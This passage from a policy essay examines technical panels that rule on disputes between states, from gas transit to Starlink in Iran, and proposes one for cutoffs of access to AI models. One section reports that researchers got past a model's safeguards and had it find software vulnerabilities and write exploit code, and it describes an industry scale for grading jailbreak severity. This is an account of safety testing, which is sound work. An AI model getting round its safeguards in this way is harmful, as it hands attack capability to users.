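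An order from Lino in April 2025 probably would not have stopped the work for long. India stopped cooperating within two weeks, and it has since rejected an order from a Court with an express power to make one. An order in 2023 might have been more effective. India was then filing documents, preparing for a site visit and arguing that the Neutral Expert was the proper authority, so ignoring his order would have been awkward. Drafters who want a panel's interim orders to work should therefore let the panel make them from its first meeting, while both governments still have reasons to take part.

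## Other technical bodies with authority over states

The engineer deciding the Ratle case could not pause construction because the Indus Waters Treaty gave him no interim powers. The Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 agreement on trade and investment in energy, itself forbids governments to change the situation during certain disputes, so no one has to order them not to. A board for radio frequencies, a boundary commission in Sudan and a group of experts on trade subsidies also give specialists some authority over governments. Only the first two have a record of decisions, and both disputes described here continued after the decision.

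### Transit disputes under the Energy Charter Treaty

Natural gas often crosses several countries. A transit country can put pressure on the countries at either end by closing the pipeline during a dispute over its fee. Stănescu's legal commentary *Article 7* quotes Article 7(6), which forbids this. In a dispute about transit, the transit country may not interrupt or reduce the existing flow of energy, or let companies under its control do so, until the procedure in Article 7(7) has ended. The only exceptions are interruptions that the transit agreement specifically allows or that the conciliator permits.

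The Energy Charter Secretariat's *Commentary to the Rules Concerning the Conduct of Conciliation of Transit Disputes* (2016) explains the procedure. A government involved in the dispute refers it in writing to the Secretary-General of the Energy Charter, who has 30 days to appoint a conciliator. The conciliator then has 90 days to bring the parties to an agreement. If that fails, the conciliator recommends a solution, or a way of reaching one, and sets interim tariffs and other terms, such as payment dates and gas quality. The parties may ignore the recommendation, but must observe the interim terms for 12 months from a date the conciliator chooses or until they resolve the dispute, whichever is sooner.

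For example, if a government refers a dispute on 1 March, the conciliator should be in place by 31 March and should decide by 29 June. Interim terms that take effect on 1 July would last until the end of the following June, so the gas would keep flowing for about sixteen months after the referral. After that, the transit country may reduce or stop the flow, unless the parties have agreed to extend the terms.

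The drafters wanted a procedure between arbitration and conciliation, which normally produces only advice. An early draft would have sent disputes to a council of the member governments, but some governments thought this too political, and the British official who chaired the drafting group doubted that the council's members would have the expertise. In February 1993, Poland proposed conciliation followed by arbitration, with clear time limits. The chairman avoided the word "arbitration" because he thought it would be a confusing name for a decision that was binding but not final. The resulting decision closely resembles a dispute board's provisional decision, except that a single person makes it and it expires after a year.

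Because one person has so much power, Norway insisted that the Secretary-General consult the governments before choosing. Each member can propose up to three candidates for a list, but the Secretary-General can appoint someone who is not on it. Since 2015 the rules have expressly required experience relevant to the dispute.

A government cannot stop the procedure by staying away, because the conciliator can set terms without it. It can object that the dispute is outside the conciliator's competence, normally within a week of learning of the appointment. The rest of the case then stops until the conciliator rejects the objection or decides to deal with it later, so even a weak objection can cause delay. In the early 2000s, governments considered allowing appeals if a conciliator exceeded their role, gave no reasons or made a manifestly unjust decision. They rejected the idea because it would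 have made the procedure too slow and complicated.

A government that disobeys the interim terms breaches the treaty, and another government can take it to arbitration under Article 27. The Secretariat also reads the treaty as requiring every member, including those outside the dispute, to respect the terms, which could matter for a pipeline that crosses four or five countries.

Interim tariffs are fairly easy to correct afterwards. Suppose a pipeline carries 10 billion cubic metres of gas a year, and the transit country wants $4 per thousand cubic metres while the shipper offers $2. The conciliator sets $3, so the shipper pays $30 million over the year. If arbitrators later decide that $2.50 was right, the transit country owes the shipper $5 million. In 2002 governments discussed a rule requiring such repayments, but they never adopted it. The Secretariat says a final settlement or award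 can still include them, with interest.

### The gas cutoffs of 2006 and 2009

Nobody had used the procedure by June 2016, more than eighteen years after the treaty came into force, and no later use is publicly known. The rules allow a public announcement only if the parties agree in writing, so a referral could be kept from the public, though the Secretary-General must tell every member government about it.

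The gas disputes between Russia and Ukraine seem to be just what the drafters had in mind. On 1 January 2006, after a quarrel about prices, the Russian state company Gazprom cut its supplies to Ukraine, and deliveries to several European countries fell for a few days. Gazprom cut Ukraine off again on 1 January 2009. Within a week, no Russian gas was reaching Europe through Ukraine, and the flow did not resume until 20 January. Russia accused Ukraine of taking gas intended for Europe and closing the pipelines, while Ukraine said that Russia had stopped sending the gas.

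Article 7 covered only part of this. Gas that Ukraine bought for its own use was not in transit, so a dispute about its price was outside the procedure. The ban on interruptions applies only to the transit country, which was Ukraine. Ukraine might have broken the ban by closing a valve, but a supplier that closed one on its own side of the border would not have. A treaty that protects access to a service has to bind everyone who can end that service, and this ban did not bind the supplier.

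Before a government can impose conciliation on another, it must also exhaust any relevant dispute resolution method the parties had already agreed on. In the Secretariat's view, this can include methods agreed between companies, if the transit country controls one of them. Gazprom and Ukraine's state gas company Naftogaz had agreed to arbitration in Stockholm. If a government had to wait for an award first, conciliation would be too slow for an emergency. The Secretariat argues for exceptions where the agreed method offers no real prospect of relief or the other side is delaying it, but it published these views seven years after the second cutoff.

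Russia's position was also a problem. It had signed the treaty and was applying it provisionally, but it never ratified it and announced in August 2009 that it would not become a party. It was long disputed whether provisional application bound Russia to the whole treaty. No rule made clear until 2015 that governments applying the whole treaty provisionally could start conciliation.

These obstacles would have given a reluctant government plenty to argue about, but they do not fully explain why nobody tried, since Ukraine and most of the European countries that lost their gas were full parties to the treaty. Lack of time may be a better explanation. The first cutoff ended within four days and the second within three weeks, when the Secretary-General might still have been choosing a conciliator. Only the automatic ban could have helped that quickly, but applying it required someone to establish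 at once who had closed which valve, and Article 7 provides no way to do this in a few days.

### The Radio Regulations Board and Starlink in Iran

The Radio Regulations Board is part of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that manages radio frequencies and satellite orbits. ITU member states elect the Board's 12 members by region for four-year terms. According to Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026), the Board is an independent authority that approves the procedures for applying the Radio Regulations, a treaty on the use of radio, and considers appeals in disputes.

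In March 2023, the Board began considering Iran's complaint about Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Iran had never licensed the service, but people there were connecting through small terminals that, according to Iran, smugglers had brought in. Norway had registered the satellite network with ITU on behalf of itself and the United States, so under ITU's rules Norway was the government mainly responsible for the network.

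Those rules allow a terminal to transmit only with the permission of the country where it is. The government that registered the network must limit transmissions to authorised terminals "to the extent practicable" and, once a country reports unauthorised use, cooperate as far as it can to end it. The Board's record, ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services in the territory of the Islamic Republic*, describes ten meetings about what these rules required.

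Iran first had to show that the terminals worked, and its tests persuaded the Board that a terminal inside the country could reach the internet abroad. In October 2023 the Board asked Norway and the United States to act immediately to disable the terminals. De Selding's *US, Norway duck issue of illicit Starlink use in Iran* reports that the two governments had already replied that SpaceX had not authorised the use and that the Iranian government might be using the service. They later pointed to SpaceX's contracts, which prohibited customers from using terminals where the service was not authorised. The United States also argued that an operator could not practicably check where every terminal was. According to Space Intel Report in July 2024, the American regulator said that denying coverage to a particular area was not practicable.

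The Board found this hard to accept because users in Iran were seeing a warning in English and Persian, so the system seemed to be detecting their location. SpaceX had disabled the terminals that Iran identified, but the Board saw no evidence that the company had tried to find the others. SpaceX had switched off service by location in other countries, and the Board later noted that the company had disabled more than 2,500 illegal terminals in one area. In 2025 the Board concluded that an operator able to locate and disable unauthorised terminals remotely had to do so.

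Norway and the United States had a serious legal argument in reply, because the Board itself admitted that the rules did not state this duty explicitly and called it an "implied requirement". Norway said it was not the Board's job to interpret what the governments had intended when they adopted the rules, and was unwilling to force its operator to act without an explicit requirement. Iran had also given few details of its own efforts to find the terminals, despite the Board's repeated requests. But the objections were about the meaning of the rule, and by then it was hard to argue that the operator was technically unable to comply.

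In March 2026 the Board found that Norway had failed to meet its obligations. Norway had not replied to the latest complaint, and the United States said that the Board was exceeding its mandate. The Board rejected that argument but acknowledged that it had no authority to suspend the network's frequency rights as a penalty for this breach. It could only "strongly urge" the two governments to have SpaceX disable the terminals.

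Apart from persuasion, the Board's main tool was publicity. In 2024, Iran asked it to publish the case on a dedicated web page. The Board twice decided this was premature, then agreed in 2025 despite concerns from Norway and the United States. Their concerns suggest that they wanted to avoid publicity, but evidently not enough to change their conduct.

The United States may also have had reasons to want the service to continue. In October 2026, the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times relayed a Reuters report, citing six former senior US officials, that successive administrations had asked SpaceX to switch Starlink on or off in various countries. The Biden administration reportedly asked for service in Iran during the protests of September 2022. If so, the Board was asking a government to stop something it had encouraged as policy, which is harder than persuading an official to supervise a careless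 company.

Iran raised the complaint again in June 2026 (ITU, *Submission by the Administration of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2026). On 4 October it summoned Norway's ambassador to protest that Norway had still taken no effective action, according to Xinhua's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations* (2026). Tehran Times' *Iran protests Norway’s inaction over unauthorized Starlink operations* mentions no finding later than the one from March.

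Iran has meanwhile tried to block Starlink. In Tehran Times' *Iran develops countermeasures against Starlink*, an Iranian official claimed that the country had disrupted about 80 percent of Starlink's data traffic in Iran during unrest in December. There is no independent confirmation of the figure. A state that wins a ruling and sees no result has an obvious incentive to act on its own.

The member states could give the Board stronger powers. ITU's highest conference met in Doha in November 2026, but the list of agreed priorities in IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) includes no such change. The Board plans to report the difficulties to the World Radiocommunication Conference in 2027, where governments can revise the radio rules. Even an explicit duty to disable terminals might achieve little unless governments also agreed on a consequence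 for ignoring it.

Iran wanted to end a service, and a state with a cutoff claim would want to restore one, but both would depend on a private company that controls the service and a foreign government that can regulate the company. Even after a finding that the company is technically able to act, that government may still decline to order it to do so.

### The Abyei Boundaries Commission

Abyei is a district between northern and southern Sudan with valuable grazing land and, within the boundaries then claimed for it, important oil fields. Its boundaries were one of the hardest questions in the 2005 peace agreement that ended Sudan's long civil war. The agreement was between the Sudanese government and an armed movement, the Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army. South Sudan became a state only in 2011, so the case is not strictly a precedent for disputes between states.

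Each side appointed five members of the Abyei Boundaries Commission, and the other five were outside experts. The United States and Britain each nominated one expert, and a regional organisation of East African states nominated three. The commission was to define the area of nine chiefdoms of the Ngok Dinka people that colonial officials had transferred to the northern province of Kordofan in 1905. If the full commission could not agree, the experts would decide, and their report would be "final and binding".

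The experts found no map that showed the area as it was in 1905. In July 2005 they reported that the Ngok Dinka had the dominant claim as far north as latitude 10°10′. They thought the Ngok and the nomadic Misseriya herders had shared the land between there and 10°35′, so they drew the boundary halfway, at 10°22′30″. The government rejected the report and said the experts had exceeded their mandate.

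The parties had not named anyone to rule on that objection. For almost three years the report had no practical effect, and in May 2008 fighting destroyed much of Abyei town and drove tens of thousands of people from their homes. Two months later, the parties agreed to let an arbitral tribunal in The Hague decide whether the experts had exceeded their mandate and, if so, draw the boundary.

The tribunal asked whether the experts' understanding of the mandate was reasonable and whether they had given sufficient reasons, not whether it would have reached the same conclusions. In July 2009 it upheld the southern boundary and the finding about the land up to 10°10′, but set aside the shared zone and the eastern and western boundaries. It drew new lines that reduced the area from roughly 18,500 square kilometres to about 10,500 and left out the Heglig oil field. One of the five arbitrators dissented.

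The tribunal set aside part of the Abyei experts' boundary largely because they had not explained it well enough, whereas the valuer in the English restaurant case gave reasons that exposed his mistake.

Both sides said they accepted the tribunal's award, but they did not finish marking the boundary on the ground. Sudanese forces seized Abyei town in May 2011, and the area's final status remained unsettled after South Sudan became independent. The tribunal corrected the experts' decision in about a year, but the boundary was only part of a conflict over which state the area would join.

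### The Permanent Group of Experts

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a more limited arrangement for prohibited subsidies, which are mainly payments that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods instead of imported ones. Under its Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures, in force since 1995, a committee of all member governments elects five independent specialists in subsidies and trade relations to a Permanent Group of Experts and replaces one of them each year.

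When one government challenges another's subsidy, a panel hears the case and may ask the group whether the subsidy is prohibited. The group must review the evidence immediately and let the government that pays the subsidy defend it. The panel sets the group's deadline and must accept its conclusion "without modification". If the group found the subsidy prohibited, the panel would recommend that the government withdraw it without delay. The group does not give the government orders, but its answer would decide the main question in the case.

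No panel is known to have asked the group, though there have been many opportunities, including the disputes between Brazil and Canada over support for their aircraft manufacturers and the European complaint about American tax breaks for exporters. The panels in these cases decided themselves whether the subsidies were prohibited. A government can also ask the group for confidential advice on its own subsidies, and such requests might never become public.

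Handing over the question would leave a panel responsible for a conclusion it could not change. A panel is meant to finish a prohibited-subsidy case within 90 days, and involving a second body would take up some of that limited time. A panel that needs technical help can consult ordinary experts and weigh their advice as it likes. Whether a subsidy depends on exports is also largely a question of how to interpret the agreement, and panel members have little reason to think others can answer it better.

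### Ignored, overruled or never used

The table compares the four arrangements. Under "binding effect", it describes what a government has to do when it receives the decision.

| | Who decides | What they decide | Binding effect | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Charter conciliator | One person appointed by the Secretary-General | Interim tariffs and terms of transit | Must comply for up to 12 months | No known use |
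| Radio Regulations Board | 12 elected members | Whether governments follow the radio rules | Already bound by the rules; the Board cannot suspend frequencies for this breach | Norway and the United States did not act on its findings about Starlink |
| Abyei Boundaries Commission | Five experts, if the full commission of 15 did not agree | The area's boundaries | Final and binding | The government rejected the report; a tribunal set part of it aside |
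| Permanent Group of Experts | Five elected specialists | Whether a subsidy is prohibited | None directly; the panel must accept the answer | No known request from a panel |

Governments refused to comply with the rulings of both the Board and the Abyei experts, but the two cases needed different remedies. In the Starlink case, the Board's ruling needed a consequence for non-compliance. More detailed findings would hardly have helped, since the Board had already spent three years answering each objection. In Sudan, the government's complaint was partly justified, and automatic enforcement of the experts' line would have imposed a decision that a tribunal later found defective. A panel that can impose serious consequences therefore also needs someone to review its mandate quickly, and the parties should appoint that reviewer in advance.

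The two unused bodies are harder to judge. According to the Energy Charter Secretariat, several governments and other interested parties thought that unclear wording had discouraged the use of conciliation. They were unsure what it meant to exhaust earlier remedies and which disputes counted as arising from transit. Some also worried that a conciliator might lack the necessary expertise, and one government noted in 1998 that the rules gave no method for calculating tariffs. The 2015 revision addressed several of these points. It let parties skip the earlier remedies by agreement and let the conciliator decide whether they had exhausted them, but it did not specify how to calculate tariffs.

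Wording is probably not the whole explanation. The rule on the Permanent Group of Experts is short and clear, yet panels have not used it. Both procedures require someone to choose to give up control. A government that refers a transit dispute risks receiving worse terms than it could get by bargaining, and a panel that consults the group must accept its answer. The threat of conciliation may also have helped to settle some transit disputes quietly, without leaving a record, but it did not prevent the 2009 cutoff, the most important case.

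Construction boards avoid this problem when the contract, like FIDIC's, requires the parties to go to the board before arbitration. If states want a technical panel to be used, they should likewise make its ruling a condition of any stronger remedy. The state that has lost access would then have to go to the panel, and the other state could not prevent it.

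## What a panel would have to decide in an AI cutoff claim

Suppose a state has contracted for 2,000 requests a minute to an advanced AI model, and its tax office starts getting errors. The state says the provider has cut it off. The provider might answer that a data centre failed, that the fault is in the tax office's own network, or that the provider's home government ordered the suspension. Nobody is known to have brought such a claim before a technical panel.

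A panel would have to determine whether access fell, by how much and since when. It would then have to decide who or what caused the fall, whether the fall crossed the threshold in the agreement, and whether an exception for safety, sanctions or national security allowed it.

### Measurement, engineering and law

How far capacity fell is a matter of measurement. If the system could handle only 1,200 requests a minute from nine o'clock on Monday, the state had 60 percent of its contracted capacity. Two engineers with the same records should get the same figure.

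Deciding the cause takes more judgment, because several things can go wrong together. An attacker might flood the service with traffic, the provider might protect itself by limiting all requests from the country, and the tax office's software might make the overload worse by resending every request that failed. Engineers can reconstruct the events and estimate how much each contributed. But whether the provider is responsible for a limit it imposed during an attack is a legal question that depends on the agreement.

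The threshold is simple to apply if the agreement gives a number. If the agreement refers to a "substantial" reduction, an engineer can still judge whether a reduction qualifies, but a government will find it easier to reject an engineer's opinion than a figure. Exceptions are hardest because they require an engineer to check the facts and a lawyer to interpret the wording.

| Question | Kind of question | What a technical panel could decide provisionally |
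|---|---|---|
| Did access fall, by how much and since when? | Measurement | All of it |
| Who or what caused the fall? | Engineering judgment, then law | The technical cause, but not who bears the risk of it |
| Did the fall cross the threshold? | Measurement, if the threshold is a number | All of it, if the agreement says how to measure |
| Did an exception allow it? | Law, applied to partly technical facts | Whether the technical facts are as claimed |

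When the answer depends on a legal point, the panel can report the result on each reading, as Lord Neuberger suggested for experts in the Barclays case. For example, it might find that the provider's limit caused the whole fall to 60 percent, and that this counts as a cutoff only if the agreement makes the provider bear the risk of attacks.

The panel should compare both sides' logs. The state's logs record the requests it sent and the provider's logs record those that arrived, so comparing them helps to locate the failure. If both sides deposited their logs with the panel every day, neither could edit them undetected after a dispute began. An independent monitor could also send test requests at regular intervals from several networks. Because a provider could answer every request with a weaker model, the monitor should also run a fixed set of tasks and compare the results with those from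 the start of the agreement.

### What counts as losing access

Several recent interruptions test this sorting, although all were commercial or domestic events rather than treaty disputes.

On 6 February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. Khan lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Accounts differ on who disconnected him. De Martin (2025), in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*, quotes a passage saying that court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled the address. Heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended its services to the court. Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*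 reports that Microsoft said the court itself had moved Khan's email to Proton.

The first two versions of events can both be true. According to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*, Microsoft said it had stayed in contact with the court when "disconnecting" the account, to keep services running. One official could therefore have lost service while the institution kept it. In an organisation with 1,000 accounts, losing one leaves 99.9 percent working, so a threshold set for the whole organisation would not detect the loss. A state that worries about particular users losing service, such as its central bank, should list them in the agreement and have their access measured separately.

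A panel could probably establish within minutes, from an administrator's log, which account made the change and when. The log would not record whether someone at the court had acted under pressure from Microsoft, or whether Microsoft had acted because of the sanctions, so the panel would need letters and witnesses to decide those questions.

In another case, the supplier openly acknowledged cutting off access. Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, told employees that Microsoft had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The company had been reviewing allegations in The Guardian about a unit of the Israeli military. A panel would have had to decide what the customer had done with the service, a largely technical question, and whether the terms prohibited it, a legal one. It would not have had to establish that access had fallen or who had ended it,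 because Microsoft had already said so. Smith also wrote that Microsoft, like every company, decides what to offer its customers. A state that wants guaranteed access is asking a provider to give up part of that freedom.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The American company Anthropic released two versions of one AI model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, a US government export control directive required Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg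 Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, describes the directive as the first known use of American export controls of this kind.

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the directive had not required a general shutdown. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

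The same outage therefore had different causes for different customers. A British ministry lost access because of the government's order, and better identity checks would not have helped its British staff. An American firm with only American staff lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners. A panel could test whether that was true, much as the Radio Regulations Board examined whether SpaceX could locate its terminals in Iran. But the answer would not matter in a claim by a foreign state, because the order covered that state's citizens anyway.

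Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said that the pause had affected customers in both countries and raised the issue of technological sovereignty, according to the Estonian site AM.ee in *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026).

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the models went offline, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted. But even the end date of the cutoff depends on the customer. Some American organisations had already regained Mythos 5 after an approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic restored its own services first and promised only to re-enable access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible".

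The restored service also differed from the one customers had lost. Anthropic had added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests, and said it would flag harmless coding work more often than before. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A monitor that counted only replies would report full availability, although some came from a model the customer had not asked for. Subscribers on several plans could use Fable 5 for only half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, and after that had to use credits. To decide when the interruption ended, a panel would have to know whether the agreement required replies, a particular model, or a particular model on particular terms.

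Sanctions can cause similar confusion about which government's rules apply. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, days after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara. Nayara argued in the Delhi High Court that neither American nor Indian law required an American company to cut off an Indian customer. Microsoft restored the services that month, and the court did not have to decide the point. The records would have shown what Microsoft switched off and when, but whether European law required it to do so was a legal question on which engineers could have offered little help.

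### An announced cutoff that never happened

Some cutoff disputes give a panel nothing to measure. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, a tool for writing software. SpaceX had completed its purchase of Cursor two weeks earlier, and the contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of control. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, giving what it described as the longest notice the contract provided. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because other companies of Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had broken them.

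When the date arrived, OpenAI extended access without setting a new deadline, according to the French technology site Clubic in *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that kept its models in the tool, which SpaceX had by then renamed Grok Build. Existing models had stayed available throughout the notice period (Constantin, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, 2026). The new agreement includes stronger protections for the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, but Clubic found almost no public details about them. The companies did not disclose the financial terms either (Reuters in The Standard, *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, 2026).

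A panel that measured availability in October would have found no reduction. The dispute was about whether OpenAI could cancel and whether past breaches by related companies justified distrust of a new owner, neither of which is a technical question. Any technical part concerned safeguards, since OpenAI said technical progress by the two teams had made the new agreement possible. A panel might have helped them define what those safeguards had to achieve.

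In August, OpenAI said it would withhold future models from Cursor, including its forthcoming Astra. Models age quickly, so a state that keeps only the old one may lose most of what it wanted. An agreement could, for example, require the provider to supply the state with any model it sells to other customers, within 30 days of the model's release. A panel could then easily check whether the provider had released a model and whether the state had received it.

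OpenAI gave 76 days' notice. A FIDIC board that received a referral the same day would have had until 20 November to decide, eight days after the proposed shutoff. An agreement between states should therefore let a state bring its claim when it receives notice of a cutoff, and the panel's time limit should be shorter than the notice period.

### A sample trigger

Drafters can settle many of the legal questions in advance by defining the event that triggers a remedy. For example, an agreement might define a cutoff as availability below 95 percent of contracted capacity for 72 consecutive hours, excluding notified maintenance. For the state contracted for 2,000 requests a minute, the threshold would be 1,900.

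This clause can be read in two ways. If "for 72 consecutive hours" means that availability must stay below 95 percent in every hour, a provider could easily evade it by shutting the service down for 71 hours, restoring it for one, and repeating this indefinitely. If it means an average over 72 hours, a complete outage of just over 3 hours and 36 minutes, or 5 percent of the period, would be enough, and an ordinary breakdown would become an international claim. Drafters could adopt the first reading but add that the count restarts only after the service has stayed above 95 percent for a full day.

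Maintenance creates a similar loophole. If announced maintenance restarted the count, a provider could schedule an hour of it every other day and never reach 72 hours. The agreement should say that maintenance pauses the count, require notice of perhaps seven days, and limit maintenance to a few hours a month. The notice requirement would prevent a provider from relabeling a failure as maintenance after it had begun.

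"Capacity" also needs a definition. If the tax office sends only 800 requests a minute and all of them are answered, that does not prove that the other 1,200 were available. The agreement could let the monitor run short tests at full load without warning the provider. It should also name the model and the lowest acceptable score on the fixed tasks, so that replies from a weaker substitute don't count.

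The clause can also simplify the question of cause. The agreement could count every reduction unless the user state's own equipment or conduct caused it, so the panel would not have to choose among the supplier, its home government, a cloud host, an attacker and the user. The provider's side would then bear the risk of its government's orders and its cloud host's failures. This seems fair when the home government is a party to the guarantee, because it should not be able to escape its promise by ordering its own company to break it. Providers would probably want an exception for attacks, at least for a few days, and the panel could decide whether an attack had occurred.

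Under such a clause, a state with a guarantee for Fable 5 would have had a claim by about 5:30 p.m. Washington time on 15 June, 16 days before the model came back, if access had ended as soon as the order arrived. But if the guarantee had covered "Anthropic's models" in general, the provider could have pointed out that all the others still worked. The clause would not have covered Khan's single account or the announced end of Cursor's access.

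A fixed threshold also has a drawback for the user. A provider could hold the service at 96 percent all year without triggering the clause, and the state would lose the equivalent of about 350 hours of full service. The state could still claim compensation in arbitration, where speed matters less.

### Safety and security exceptions

No government is likely to promise access to advanced AI without an exception for safety or national security. Critics can fairly object that this exception would defeat the guarantee, because a supplier that wants to cut off a customer will always invoke it. The exception is easy to invoke, and the evidence may be secret. In the Fable 5 case, according to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern, and the government had by then supplied only verbal evidence.

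One reply is to have the panel decide only whether the stated technical ground exists, and let the government judge whether the policy is wise. The Fable 5 dispute shows where that line might fall. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. It reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight it tried could produce the same demonstration. A panel could have repeated those tests within days, and would have needed to, because Anthropic wanted the order lifted.

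The panel could then have reported that the bypass existed and whether it gave users anything they could not get elsewhere. The government would still have decided whether the remaining risk justified excluding every foreigner.

Anthropic never denied that the bypass worked, and it thinks no provider can make a model completely resistant to such techniques, known as jailbreaks. If the exception applied whenever someone had found a jailbreak, the technical ground would almost always exist and the panel's review would achieve nothing. The exception should therefore require a jailbreak of a stated severity.

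Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners have started to draft a scale that might serve this purpose. As Anthropic describes the current proposal, it would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone else could find or obtain it.

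The companies want the jailbreak scale to guide their own response and give governments a common measure of risk. Their proposal does not deal with guarantees between states or how to settle disputes about them. But two governments could adopt such a scale and agree on the score at which a supplier may suspend service. Choosing that score would be a policy decision, and they would make it before either knew which of them it would favour in a particular case. They might also want people outside the industry to set the scale, since the companies drafting it sell the models it would be used to judge.

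International trade law already divides questions in a similar way. In 2019, a World Trade Organization panel ruled on Russia's restrictions on goods crossing its territory from Ukraine. The panel held that it could objectively examine whether there was an emergency in international relations, but it largely let Russia judge what its own security required. Russia won because the panel found that there was an emergency. The United States rejects this approach and maintains that each government alone decides when its security interests are at stake. As the home of several leading AI companies, it might refuse even a narrow technical review.

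A government may also say that it can't reveal how it learned of a danger. The agreement could let one panel member with a security clearance inspect the evidence and report only whether it supports the stated ground. If the government refuses this inspection, the panel could treat the ground as unproven, and a later tribunal could correct that finding if the government produced its evidence there.

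Some grounds for a cutoff have no technical content. If a government imposes sanctions because it disapproves of a state's foreign policy, a panel can check that an order exists, when it took effect and whom it covers, but little else. Technical review would not protect a state from such an order. The agreement could protect it by counting a stoppage for policy reasons as a cutoff, while letting the government order one without having to prove anything.

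## How a panel could order provisional relief

The design below is hypothetical, because no government has publicly accepted a technical panel with power over access to AI. It draws on past practice under construction contracts and treaties, and most of its parts respond to a failure in that practice. The time periods and amounts are illustrative.

### The panel

When the agreement begins, the two governments would appoint a panel of two engineers who have run large AI systems and one lawyer. Each member would have an alternate, because waiting for a sick member to recover could use up much of a short timetable. Members would serve one six-year term and decide by majority, unlike the Channel Tunnel's panel, which had to be unanimous.

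If the governments could not agree on a member within 28 days, an outside authority would choose one, as FIDIC's President can. If that authority did nothing for ten days, a second would make the choice. The Indus Waters Treaty had no such substitute when the World Bank paused appointments for almost six years.

The panel also needs a way to examine secret material. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), provides for closed technical sessions and short-notice inspections. But its Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, must approve those inspections, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. A similar veto in an access guarantee would let the supplier's government stop an inquiry into its own cutoff.

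The governments would do better to agree in advance on two inspectors with security clearance, either of whom could examine the evidence. A government that grants a clearance can withdraw it, so the agreement should treat a withdrawal during a case as a refusal to allow inspection.

Both sides would deposit monitoring data every day. The panel needs only the time of each request and reply, any error code and the name of the model that answered, so a ministry would not have to let outsiders read its requests. Each side could add a hash of the full record, a short digital fingerprint that would no longer match if someone later altered the record. The daily data would show the panel what normal service looked like before the dispute, much as a standing board learns about the rock from its site visits.

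The agreement has to grant the panel interim powers expressly, because Michel Lino, the Neutral Expert in the Ratle case, could find none in the annexe governing his role. The Model Law on arbitration, which many countries have copied into their own statutes, offers tested wording. According to the Hong Kong Department of Justice's *Hong Kong Vis East Moot Annual Lecture* (2019), it lets arbitrators order a party to maintain or restore the existing state of affairs, refrain from harming the proceedings, preserve assets or preserve evidence. For a cutoff, the powers to maintain or restore the existing state of affairs and to preserve evidence matter most.

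The panel could also proceed if a state stayed away, as Lino did in Vienna. The governments would name one reviewer in advance to rule quickly on any claim that the panel had exceeded its authority. Sudan's government and its opponents had no such reviewer after the Abyei report, and nobody ruled on that question for four years.

### From notice to finding in 14 days

Several existing procedures suggest how fast a panel could work. The ICC provides emergency arbitrators, who rule on urgent requests before the full tribunal exists. *ICC 2026 rules emergency arbitrations ex parte upgrade*, a note by the law firm A&O Shearman, says that the ICC aims to appoint one within two days and that the arbitrator then has 15 days to decide. The draft treaty on superintelligence gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, while the Chemical Weapons Convention allows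 ten days for an answer.

The International Court of Justice can also order interim measures quickly. Ukraine asked it for measures against Russia on 26 February 2022, as Lawfare reported, and the Court ordered them 18 days later. In 1999 it took about a day to order the United States to delay the execution of Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, but Arizona executed him anyway.

A standing panel would already be in place, so 14 days seems achievable for a first finding.

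| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The state files its notice, and the chair orders both sides to preserve their logs |
| 2 | The supplier acknowledges the notice and states its ground for the cutoff |
| 3 | The chair may order service to continue or resume until the panel decides |
| 5 | The supplier gives its full answer and any missing data |
| 6 to 9 | The engineers compare logs and run tests, and an inspector examines secret material |
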